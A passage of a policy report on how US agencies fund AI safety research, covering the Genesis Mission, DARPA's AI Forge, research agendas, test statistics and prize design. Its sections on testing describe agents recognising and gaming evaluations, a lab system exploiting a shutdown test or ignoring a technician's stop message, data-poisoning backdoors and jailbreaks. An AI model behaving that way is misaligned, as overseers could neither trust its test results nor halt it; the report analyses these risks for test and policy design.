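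AI safety does not fit this format easily, because every entry has to present AI as a solution and safety research is about the problems AI can cause. Companies also own most of the leading models, so an agency cannot offer a government collection of them as it can with its nuclear or medical data. An entry on AI safety is still possible, because researchers can use one AI system to look for faults in another, and the government has secure computers and weapons experts that few companies can match.

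#### Autonomous laboratories

The entry on autonomous laboratories describes experiments run by people as a bottleneck and proposes combining robots, automatically generated hypotheses, real-time analysis and feedback. If such a laboratory chose its own chemical reactions, staff would need ways to limit the materials it could use, detect a dangerous result and stop the equipment. The entry does not mention any of these. The national laboratories have their own safety rules, but the challenge does not include research on whether those rules still work when an AI system chooses the experiments.

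#### Software understanding

The challenge on software understanding is closer to safety research. It concerns the ability to check whether software works safely and securely under all conditions. The government depends on old programs and outside suppliers' software that it cannot fully verify. The entry links this weakness to several past failures, including the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients, and the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into networks through a trusted supplier.

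Experts now do much of this checking by hand. Under the proposal, AI agents would break a large question into smaller ones, choose tools for each and assemble the evidence. They would work with mathematical methods that can prove statements about a program. According to the Department of Energy, specialists expect a mature system of this kind to improve capabilities by 10 to 100 times. They think building it would take decades by traditional methods, and that AI could shorten this to years.

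This entry also concerns using AI to inspect other things, in this case ordinary programs such as the software inside industrial equipment. It does not mention checking the behaviour of AI models. Tools that find hidden faults in a supplier's code could still help AI safety by examining code that an AI system has written, or by checking the conventional software around a model, including its access limits and shutdown procedure. They would reveal much less about the model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than instructions that an engineer can read line by line.

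#### Safety as a feature of the tools

Words associated with AI safety do appear in other entries, most often in those on nuclear work. The programme for designing weapon components would let engineers monitor and steer the AI process and would record the reasons for design choices. Another entry on nuclear deterrence specifies "human-supervised" AI and leaves specialists responsible for the most serious technical judgements. The entry on nuclear power plants calls for explainable AI and for people to take part in the workflow, and the one on materials design calls for "interpretable" and "trustworthy" systems.

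These requirements apply to particular tools. A weapons laboratory that builds an interpretable design tool may publish nothing that helps others interpret a general-purpose model, and much of its work will be secret. Still, the requirements show that the agencies recognise the problem in areas where a mistake would do the most harm.

The challenges are more specific about performance. Their targets include:

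- building and licensing nuclear power plants at least twice as fast, and cutting operating costs by more than half
- making decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster
- halving the time it takes to develop a new drug within ten years.

No entry has a similar target for how reliable or controllable its AI must be. Several entries also set goals for AI capabilities. For example, the challenge on fundamental physics calls for AI that can reason about physics instead of only recognising patterns, and another aims to speed up data centre construction in order to win "the AI race".

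The list could still change. In the 2028 memorandum, Kratsios and Vought invite agencies to "propose new or expanded challenges consistent with their own priorities", so NSF or NIST could propose one on AI safety.

### The critical technologies list of August 2026

The August strategy again uses the Action Plan's language. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, OSTP must send Congress a science and technology strategy after each new National Security Strategy. An appendix to the White House document updates OSTP's list of critical and emerging technologies, meaning those that are or may become critically important to national security.

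The second of the list's 14 areas is "Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy", which has 12 subfields. The ninth subfield is "Interpretability and control" and the tenth is "Adversarial robustness and AI security". The eighth, on identifying and authenticating autonomous agents, is also relevant to control, since an operator who cannot tell which AI agent is acting will have trouble stopping the right one.

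Most of the other subfields are about making AI more capable or deploying it, such as large language models, swarms of AI agents, autonomous vehicles, and autonomous command and control. These are also the areas where a failure of control could do the most damage. For example, an army that lets software direct weapons needs to know that the software will stop when ordered to.

The White House also discusses AGI, which it says could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It wants the United States to lead the field so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not surprise the country, and it expressly rejects halting technological progress. The strategy supports mutual restraint between rivals in some areas, citing the bans on chemical and biological weapons as examples, but does not propose it for AI.

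The August strategy differs from what Kratsios and Vought wrote in July because it is about defence, while they were covering the whole research budget and, on AI, mainly faster science. In the Action Plan, the White House had also justified interpretability and control by their value to national security. The administration seems to support this research most clearly where it would make AI dependable enough for military use, and to give it less attention where AI is a tool for civilian scientists.

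The White House presents the two documents as consistent. The memorandum sets budget priorities for 2028, and the strategy gives more detailed guidance on national security research. Both tell agencies to add to private investment instead of competing with it. But the strategy also says agencies should bear more of the cost of "critical security needs where there is less incentive for private investment". This supports funding interpretability better than anything in the July memorandum, if an agency can show a security need that companies are not already meeting.

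### What a listing obliges an agency to do

The lists differ in how much they ask of agencies as well as in what they contain.

| List | Date | Content on AI safety | What it asks of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI R&D Strategic Plan | May 2023 | A full strategy, including monitoring, attacks and existential risk | Focus and coordinate research on nine strategies |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Interpretability, control, robustness and evaluation | Start a DARPA-led programme and a hackathon, among other actions |
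| Fiscal year 2027 memorandum | September 2025 | Interpretability, controllability, steerability, robustness and evaluation | Give the subjects priority in budget requests |
| Fiscal year 2028 memorandum | July 2026 | None | Support the Genesis Mission and favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do |
| Genesis Mission challenges | Summer 2026 | None as a subject; some requirements for particular tools | Align research funding with the challenges where appropriate |
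| Critical technologies list | August 2026 | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security | Include a "dedicated focus" on each of the 14 areas |

The August list has the strongest wording in favor of safety research, but in it the White House mainly asks agencies with relevant work to maintain a dedicated focus on American leadership in whole areas, such as AI and autonomy. The White House says the subfields only illustrate what each area covers, so an agency can follow the strategy without funding interpretability.

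OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate separate strategies or plans for the listed technologies. The AI strategy or plan could set goals for interpretability and control, or designate an agency to lead the work.

The 2028 memorandum has a firmer requirement, but it concerns how agencies fund research, not which subjects they choose. By 19 October 2026, 90 days after Kratsios and Vought signed the memorandum, every agency with at least $3 billion in research funding for fiscal year 2026 must send them an action plan. The plans must cover practices such as longer grants, faster reviews and greater use of prizes. Choices about subjects belong in the separate budget requests, so a complete action plan need not mention AI safety.

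In those budget requests, agencies should describe their proposed work for the Genesis Mission. They should also report how much of their research is basic, applied or closer to a finished product, and justify any large increase in later-stage work. OMB will be able to use this information to compare agencies' support for Genesis. It will not have similar information about interpretability or control, because the memorandum does not ask for it.

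Suppose an NSF official wants to start an interpretability programme in fiscal year 2028. The official can cite the August list and argue that the work is basic research with wide public benefits that companies would not pay for. An OMB examiner could reply that AI companies already employ interpretability researchers and that the year's budget memorandum does not name the subject. The previous year's memorandum did. The August list came only weeks before agencies usually send in their requests, probably too late to change many of them.

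## What the research is and how progress could be measured

Before an agency can fund "safety and controls", someone has to turn the phrase into questions that researchers can answer and results that officials can check. Three American research agendas try to do this:

- DARPA's *AI Forge* report of June 2026 sets out problems for a new programme that the AI Action Plan had called for.
- *Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of an NSF workshop of university researchers.
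- The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the work of an expert committee. The Academies are private institutions that advise the government on science.

These agendas share four lines of research: interpretability, robustness, evaluation, and assurance for systems that could injure people. Research on control overlaps with all four. DARPA says it aims to build systems that reliably do what people intend and that people can still correct and oversee as the systems become more capable.

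### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find what inside a model produced a particular output. The simplest method is to look for correlations, such as a group of internal values that is usually high when a model writes about chemistry. A stronger method is to change internal values directly. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of France, then for the capital of Spain, and copy one internal value from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Madrid, that part of the model helps represent which country the question is about.

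DARPA wants more of this second kind of work, because many current methods show only that some feature mattered. An operator in a crisis needs to know which mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. DARPA also wants tools that explain a long series of actions by an agent, an AI system that plans and uses software tools on its own.

Knowing how a model works can help attackers as well as defenders. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of "circuits", groups of components that work together inside a model. If researchers find the circuit behind a harmful behaviour, they may be able to block that behaviour, but an attacker could use the same finding to trigger it.

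The main gap is scale. Experts still do much of the work by hand, and some studies cover only toy examples whose results may not carry over to other models. Software could write the explanations instead, but DARPA warns that it might produce fluent accounts that are wrong. Neither DARPA nor the workshop's participants give a number for how often today's explanations are right. One way to get one would be to give people an explanation and measure how much better they predict what the model does with new inputs.

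### Robustness

Adversarial training is a common way to make a model more robust against attackers. Researchers search for small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, that make the model fail, and then train the model on the altered examples with the correct answers. This tends to help against the attacks they tried, but it doesn't guarantee protection against others.

Formal verification can guarantee that no change to a picture, up to a certain size, will make a model mislabel it. A program calculates the range of outputs that such changes could produce. If the model would still label a picture of a stop sign correctly across the whole range, the guarantee holds. When the range is too wide to settle the question, the program splits the problem into cases and checks each one. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can create about a million.

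The computation required has limited verification to small problems. The National Academies committee, whose report covers knowledge up to the end of 2024, found that the leading methods in an annual verification competition were still using small image datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, whose images are only 28 to 64 pixels wide. The committee judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models and saw no feasible way to scale existing methods to foundation models.

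Even a complete proof covers only the changes to an input that researchers thought to specify. Most work on vision limits how far each pixel may change, but a car's camera has to deal with rain and fog. According to *Science of Safe AI*, studies of language models have a similar weakness because they rely on hand-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DARPA expects future attackers to use AI systems that make thousands of attempts per second and learn from each one.

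An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data. A small, fixed number of corrupted files can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. DARPA thinks developers probably cannot guarantee clean data when they train on much of the internet, so it wants models that remain safe even if some of the data is bad.

### Evaluation

Evaluation means finding out what a system will do once people use it. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Most benchmarks measure accuracy. The National Academies committee pointed to a broader one from 2022, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which scores models on seven properties: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and speed. It also shows which properties tend to rise or fall together.

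Such benchmarks test a model separately from the system around it. An X-ray model may do well on a benchmark and then do badly in a hospital with older scanners, or its doctors may trust it too much. The committee found very little research on testing whole systems in the places where people use them. It separated three qualities that such tests should cover:

- reliability, or performance in the expected conditions
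- robustness, or performance when conditions are somewhat different
- resilience, or the ability to cope with and recover from the unexpected.

Machine learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models and more recently on their robustness. The committee found resilience "largely unaddressed".

DARPA says today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in the real world. It wants testers to disrupt the system during the test. They might cut off a data source or change the conditions mid-task, then record how the agent fails. It also wants estimates of how often rare but catastrophic failures will occur, which an average score can hide.

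### Assurance in safety-critical systems

Before a railway or hospital uses a new system, its engineers often write an assurance case, an organised argument that lists the hazards, the safeguards against each one and the evidence that those safeguards work. Assurance cases are hard to write for machine learning systems. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argued that this difficulty has sharply limited the technology's economic benefits.

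The National Academies committee compared the best vision model's performance with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, a maximum error rate of one in a billion. The model was 97.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, so its error rate was 30 million times higher than the requirement allows.

That comparison is only a rough guide. The 97.0% figure comes from a 2019 paper and appears to measure how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Misreading one picture is also much less serious than a crash, because a car sees the same object many times.

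Engineers therefore try to build a safe system out of unreliable parts. The committee suggested adding fault detection, or sensors such as radar that still work when a camera fails. If six sensors each missed 3% of obstacles independently, all six would miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. In practice, failures are not independent. Heavy rain can affect several sensors at once, and an odd-looking obstacle can confuse several models trained on similar data.

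A part can also indicate how uncertain its output is, so that the rest of the system can handle that output cautiously. One method is conformal prediction. Researchers take labelled pictures that the model did not train on and measure how poorly it rated each correct label. They set a cut-off that 99% of those correct labels would pass. For a new picture, the model outputs every label that passes. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might produce one label, while a blurred one might produce several. The output will include the correct label about 99% of the time, as long as the new pictures resemble the earlier ones.

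A 99% guarantee still leaves one error in a hundred, and simple labels are easier to handle than the predictions a self-driving car has to make about the paths of all the vehicles and pedestrians around it. The committee found no general way to express uncertainty about predictions that complex, or to check that the stated uncertainty is accurate. These are two of the ten research gaps it identified.

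### How AI Forge works

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge in collaboration with CAISI. DARPA announced the programme in *AI Forge* (2026) on 1 June, a little over ten months after the Action Plan recommended one like it. At a workshop in January, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had helped choose its 15 challenges, five for each of the plan's three subjects.

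| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Build models that recognise when they are unsure and ask for help | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Record where every part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who learn from repeated attempts |
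| Automate explanations and verify them | Confine agents in secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach | Protect groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them |
| Explain an agent's goals, plans and use of tools | Correct an agent while it is running | Protect systems that keep learning from new data |
| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Predict how an agent will perform in use | Measure robustness well enough to support certification |

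DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months and sets no numerical target for any of them. Systems that keep learning while in use are easier to corrupt, but DARPA judges that their military benefits outweigh the risks. It asks researchers to make such systems secure rather than avoid them.

Projects go through a forum of universities, companies and agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the forum's software, describes the process:

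1. Riverside Research, which manages the applications and contracts, sends a call for proposals to the universities in the forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners.
4. Each winner has 12 months to do the work.
5. The team demonstrates its results to the council.

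In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, with computing budgeted separately. An earlier notice to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. Teams should normally release their work under an open-source licence, so civilian researchers could use tools developed for the military. National laboratories may not take part.

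DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their expertise. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first round has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* page, so it is too early to judge the programme by its research.

### Where the three agendas differ

The agendas are based on different ideas of safety. The National Academies committee considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment. It focused on systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and left out chatbots, cybersecurity and the role of human operators. This scope excludes most of what DARPA means by adversarial robustness.

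Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a February 2025 workshop for researchers with grants from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, along with specialists in language models and learning theory. The participants grouped definitions of safety by whether they concern the system's state, its attackers or its users. Under the definitions concerned with users, a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason is unsafe.

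For a delivery drone that uses AI to plan its route, the committee would want to know how often the drone hits something. The workshop's participants would also ask whether people on the ground can understand what it is about to do. DARPA would mainly ask whether an enemy could take control of the drone or mislead it.

They also differ on how much proof to ask for. The committee wanted machine learning components to maintain "verified levels of accuracy" in all the conditions they are designed for. Researchers at the workshop compared worst-case guarantees, which cover every situation within set assumptions, with probabilistic ones, which can miss rare events. Some worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow may cause the driver behind to crash. DARPA wants the strongest evidence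 it can get, but also controls that do not slow down a military operation.

The workshop's participants described the problems as long-term research, while AI Forge gives each team a year. That may be enough time to build a test or a monitoring tool, but probably not to work out why large models fail in situations unlike their training.

DARPA and the workshop's participants agree that companies neglect some of this research because it is hard to make money from. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the research agenda of the private funder Schmidt Sciences, makes the same argument. The argument would help an agency show that it is following the White House's instruction to favour work that industry is unlikely to do, but university researchers and their funders have an interest in making it. The workshop and the committee are also not fully independent of each other. Open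 Philanthropy paid for the National Academies study and contributed to the NSF programme, and George Pappas, who chaired the committee, took part in the workshop.

### How many tests would show that a system is safe?

A measurable safety goal is often a maximum failure rate. Suppose testers want to show that a system fails less often than some rate *p*, and they see no failures in *n* independent trials.

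If the true failure rate were exactly *p*, the chance of success in each trial would be 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can claim 95% confidence when that chance falls to 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, the number of trials needed is about 3/*p*.

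| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 10%.

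If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. They must also decide on the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the results look good would invalidate that confidence level.

In a contest, a 95% confidence level makes it easier for a team to win by luck as more teams enter. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. If 20 teams enter such systems, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64%. The organisers could reduce this risk by making each apparent winner pass a second, fresh set of trials.

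Testers can sometimes manage with fewer trials if they already know something about the system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends including such knowledge through Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new data. If earlier evidence is worth 1,000 trials without a failure, another 1,995 without a failure would be enough to set a limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. It is hard to decide how much the earlier evidence is worth, and for a new kind of AI model, the developer and the regulator may disagree widely.

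### When a perfect test result is misleading

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose 1% of real requests to a medical assistant are in a language it handles badly, and it fails on half of those. Its failure rate is then five in 1,000. If the testers use only English, they may see no failures in 2,995 trials and conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000, and more trials in English would not reveal the problem.

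The National Academies committee suggested a partial solution. Testers would divide a task into scenarios and estimate how much harm a failure could do in each. Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A system would pass only if its total risk stayed below a limit across a range of possible mixtures of scenarios, including one in which the share of requests in the difficult language doubled. This method covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, and it requires many trials. Ten scenarios with 2,995 trials each would take almost 30,000.

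Trials must also be independent. A team might write 100 questions and reword each of them 30 times to get 3,000 trials. If the system gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the team effectively has 100 trials, which can only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Schmidt Sciences found that many current safety tests are highly correlated, so passing several may provide little more evidence than passing one.

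Attackers are another problem because they do not choose inputs at random. A model may fail on only one prompt in ten million, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. This is one reason DARPA lists measuring robustness as a separate challenge.

The assumption most specific to AI is that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A brake cannot detect that it is on a test track, but DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment and "game" the evaluation.

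Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise fails one task in 100, including in real use. Its failure rate in testing is one in 10,000, so it has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. In real use, its failure rate is ten times the limit of one in 1,000. More trials would only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to distinguish a test from real use. Interpretability could also help if researchers learned to detect when a model has recognised a test. Monitoring after release would show how the model behaves in real use, but by then a failure could harm someone.

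### A sample safety challenge and how to game it

The Genesis Mission's challenge on autonomous laboratories does not ask for research on how to stop one. A safety challenge could deal with that directly:

- Problem: an AI system plans chemical reactions and runs them with robotic equipment. Staff must be able to stop it at any time.
- Target: within ten seconds of a stop order, every heater is off and every valve is closed. The system starts nothing new until staff allow it.
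- Success measure: a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, shown by 2,995 independent trials with no failures.
- Test: the organisers choose simulated experiments at random from a secret collection and give each stop order at a random moment.
- Usefulness: the system must also complete 90% of another set of experiments when nobody interrupts it, so that a system that does nothing cannot win.
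- Validation: the organisers check the state of the equipment themselves instead of relying on the system's own log. An independent laboratory then repeats 50 trials with real equipment.

This is specific enough to meet the AI Grand Challenges Act's rules for a challenge. The 50 real trials are a weak check because 50 successes can only rule out failure rates above about 6%, but thousands of real trials would take too long and use too many chemicals.

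A team could still win without making the laboratory safer. When a reaction gives off heat, chemists often add one ingredient slowly so that they can stop the reaction by closing a valve. The team might instead program its system to add everything at the start. The valves would already be closed when most stop orders arrived, and the system would only need to turn off the heater. It would pass the test, but the mixture in the flask could keep getting hotter until it boiled over. The system would be more dangerous than one that added the ingredient slowly and sometimes took 11 seconds to close a valve.

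If the team trained the system automatically to score well on the target, the system could find the same shortcut without anyone meaning to cheat. That would be specification gaming, the problem the White House described in its 2023 plan.

The organisers could fix this by measuring the temperature and pressure in the flask for an hour after each order. Other loopholes would remain. The system might recognise the simulator by its unusually clean sensor readings, or obey the official stop command but ignore a technician who types "wait, don't add that". A score can also go up because the underlying model has become more capable, even though the team has done no new safety work.

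Schmidt Sciences calls for tests with two properties that this first version lacked. Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure, which here is whether the laboratory is safe and not just whether the valves are closed. Predictive validity means that a good score predicts good results in use. Construct validity was less of a problem in DARPA's desert races because the vehicles had to perform the task DARPA wanted done. Safety usually means that something does not happen, so organisers have to measure a substitute for safety.

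The organisers can make the substitute harder to exploit by keeping the tests secret, paying outside experts to look for failures, and changing the tests regularly, as DARPA proposes for AI Forge. But changing the tests makes progress harder to measure. If scores rise, the systems may be safer or the new test may be easier. To find out which, the organisers could keep some old trials secret and run each year's systems on those as well.

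## Prizes, grants and agency programmes as ways to pay for it

An agency that wants a reliable way to stop an autonomous laboratory can offer a prize for a system that passes a test, give researchers a grant to study the problem, or hire teams and manage their work. Its choice affects who loses money if the research fails, and therefore who is willing to try.

### How each instrument works

In a prize competition, the agency defines the problem and publishes the rules and the prize amount. Teams enter at their own expense and use whatever method they like. The organisers test every entry the same way, and the agency pays the winners. If every entry fails, the agency awards no money, so the teams bear most of the risk. The agency still has to pay for the event and design a test that only a good system can pass.

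With a research grant, the agency names a broad subject and the researchers define the problem. NSF described the usual steps in its 2023 call for AI safety proposals, two years before an executive order gave political appointees the final decision on grants:

1. A university submits a plan and a budget.
2. An NSF programme officer reads the proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts.
3. The officer advises a division director to fund or decline it. NSF tries to reach a decision within six months.
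4. A grants officer reviews the finances and commits the money.
5. The researchers do the work over several years. They report to NSF every year, then write a final report and a summary for the public.

With a grant, the government bears the risk of failure, because researchers keep the money even if their idea doesn't work. Experts examine the plan closely, but NSF does not repeat the research to check the result, and it posts the public summary exactly as the researchers submit it. The call sets no penalty for disappointing results, though researchers who miss a report may wait longer for their next award.

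In a managed programme, a programme manager divides the problem into tasks and chooses teams for each. The agency usually pays in stages. If a team misses a target, the manager can change its task or end its contract, so the government bears the risk but can limit its losses. DARPA does much of its work this way. AI Forge has some of the same features, since agencies and companies set its 15 challenges and NSF expects university-led teams to propose work that fits them. DARPA has given $1.8 million to the University of Maryland and New York University to develop tests of how robust and accurate language models are, according to TRAILS, a research institute that includes some of the team.

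The success of a managed programme depends heavily on who runs it. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to recruit leading scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as programme officers for limited terms and to give them real freedom to define technical problems.

| | Prize competition | Research grant | Managed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | The agency, in the rules | Researchers, within the agency's subject | The programme manager |
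| Who bears the risk of failure | Mostly the entrants | The agency | The agency, one stage at a time |
| When the agency pays | After the test | During the research | As teams reach their targets |
| Who checks the result | The organisers | Other scientists, if they take an interest | The manager, sometimes with outside testers |
| Main weakness | A team may pass the test without solving the problem | Nobody may check or use the result | A poor manager can misdirect every team |

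### What a prize is worth to an entrant

Suppose an agency offers a $1 million prize and ten equally good teams enter. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, so the prize is worth $100,000 per team on average. If competing costs a team $500,000, a team that wants only the prize money will lose $400,000 on average and should stay out.

More generally, if *n* equal teams compete for a prize *P*, each can expect *P*/*n*. If each team's costs are *c*, entering for the money makes sense only when

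*P*/*n* ≥ *c*, or *n* ≤ *P*/*c*.

If the prize is $1 million and each team spends $500,000 to compete, at most two teams can expect to cover their costs. To attract ten, the agency would have to offer $5 million. These figures assume that somebody wins. If there is an even chance that every entry fails the test, the $1 million contest can support only one team, which would just break even on average.

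These averages don't show how much a single team can lose. Nine of the ten teams get nothing back from the organisers, however good their work. A large company can absorb a loss of $500,000, but a small firm or university laboratory may not be able to, and those are often the outsiders a prize is supposed to attract.

Teams enter contests that look like bad bets because they expect to gain something besides the prize. A team that builds a faster system for designing drugs can sell the system even if it loses the contest. If the system is worth $400,000 to the team, entering makes sense.

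What a team gains from safety research depends on the problem. A company that makes hospital software more reliable can charge more for it. A security firm can use a good result to find customers, and academics can publish papers and attract students. But a better way to stop or limit an AI system mainly protects people who are not paying for it. An AI company could use such a method in its own models, but if the contest rules require the winner to publish, the company can copy the result without competing.

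An agency can make up for the missing product. Kratsios and Vought suggest combining prizes with advance purchase commitments, faster regulatory approval or access to federal testing facilities. If the agency promises to buy the winning system on terms that would earn the winner $4 million in profit, each of the ten teams can expect another $400,000, which exactly fills the gap. But the teams have to believe the promise, and an agency can't be sure that Congress will give it the money in two years.

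### The three-to-one target

In the research budget memorandum for 2028, Kratsios and Vought wrote that prizes should aim for "at least a 3:1 leverage of private to Federal investment". To meet that target, a $1 million federal prize would have to attract at least $3 million in private money.

Ten teams that spent $300,000 each would meet the target. They would spend $3 million in total to compete for $1 million, so they would have to expect at least $2 million in other benefits, or $200,000 each. The $2 million total does not depend on the number of teams. Teams that care only about the prize will not knowingly spend more in total than it is worth, so the ratio of their spending to the prize money cannot exceed one to one.

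The target therefore favours contests whose entrants can sell what they build. An agency would expect a prize for faster chip design to meet it much more easily than a prize for shutting down runaway AI agents. Kratsios and Vought did not exempt safety or any other subject with a weak market, although elsewhere in the memorandum they told agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. An agency that follows both instructions may be unable to raise private money for the problems companies neglect.

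The memorandum's paragraph on prizes does not specify what agencies should count as federal investment, and the amount teams would have to contribute depends heavily on this. DARPA's 2005 desert race had a $2 million prize and 23 starting vehicles. If only the prize counts, the target would have required $6 million from the teams, or about $260,000 per vehicle. If the $7.8 million that DARPA spent on running the event also counts, the figure rises to about $1.3 million per vehicle.

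A foundation could solve the problem for a safety prize by adding, for example, $3 million to a federal prize of $1 million. The contest would then meet the target before any team spent anything, and the $4 million prize would have an expected value of $400,000 for each of ten teams with equal chances of winning. The AI Grand Challenges Act would let NSF accept such gifts.

Even a high ratio is weak evidence of results. If ten teams all try the same idea, nine of them have spent private money on duplicate work, but the ratio is just as high as if they had tried ten different ideas.

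### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research. Teams had to build AI systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The contest was about protecting ordinary programs, not controlling AI models, and an attacker could use some of the same abilities to find flaws to exploit. But it is close enough to safety research to show how an AI prize works.

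#### Prize money and costs

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) announced that the top seven each won $2 million and a place in the final. A year later, the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

Those prizes total $22.5 million, an average of about $536,000 for each of the 42 teams. A team with costs of $500,000 could have entered for the money alone if it thought its chances were average. Paying in two rounds also reduced the teams' risk. One team in six won at least $2 million, and the finalists had that money a year before the contest ended.

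Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models to support the challenge, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The three-to-one target did not yet exist, but meeting it would have required $67.5 million in private investment. The three donations came to just over $1 million, so the 42 teams would have had to spend an average of nearly $1.6 million each to provide the rest.

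Some teams had wealthy backers. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 42 members and Samsung's support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. It planned to give a large part of its prize to the Georgia Institute of Technology for research. The other two prizewinners were security companies, which told Infosecurity Magazine that they would use the money for future projects.

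#### How the organisers scored it

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code. The organisers added flaws to real programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that an AI system could not have seen the answers in its training data. The seven systems worked alone on 53 projects for about 143 hours. Each team could use up to $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits.

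The systems earned points for four kinds of work:

- an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, which proves that there is a flaw (1 to 2 points)
- a patch that removes the flaw without breaking the program (3 to 6 points)
- a correct judgement on whether a warning about a flaw is real (0.5 to 1 point)
- a report that links the findings about one flaw (up to 7 points, or a loss of up to 7 if a link is wrong).

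Proofs, patches and judgements were worth half as much at the deadline as at the start. Teams also lost points for guessing. A team that was right only 40% of the time on a project lost 13% of its score there. To catch weak patches, the organisers tested each one against the crash-causing inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only a team's own example could fail.

The organisers had changed some of these rules after the semifinal, in which a system could patch only flaws it had found. They also held three unscored rounds before the final. These rounds exposed faults in both the teams' systems and the organisers' own.

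#### Flaws found and patched

Together, the finalists' systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal, teams found 37% and patched 25%. The gain is large, but the tasks, rules and budgets changed between rounds, so it is not a clean measure of progress. Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

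The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The maintainers of one C program independently found and fixed one of those six flaws. The teams produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the $152 covers only the cost of running the systems. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total for the final round at $359,000, which excludes the prizes and two years of development.

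Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the next team. Zhang and colleagues found that it won mainly because its system kept running, while the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Theori came third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, after losing 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Without those penalties, it would have come second and won another $1.5 million.

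Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools on the planted flaws under ideal conditions. A standard fuzzer, which feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 for about $120 when the researchers gave it a crash-causing input for each flaw. The finalists solved many problems that these tools could not, but a system that only applied the standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. One of the researchers, Taesoo Kim, led Team Atlanta and has an interest in the contest's reputation, though this finding is unflattering to the contest.

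So the prize money mostly rewarded good engineering, which is what a hospital or power company would want from such a tool. An agency looking for new scientific ideas about AI safety would have less reason to copy the prize's design.

#### Use after the contest

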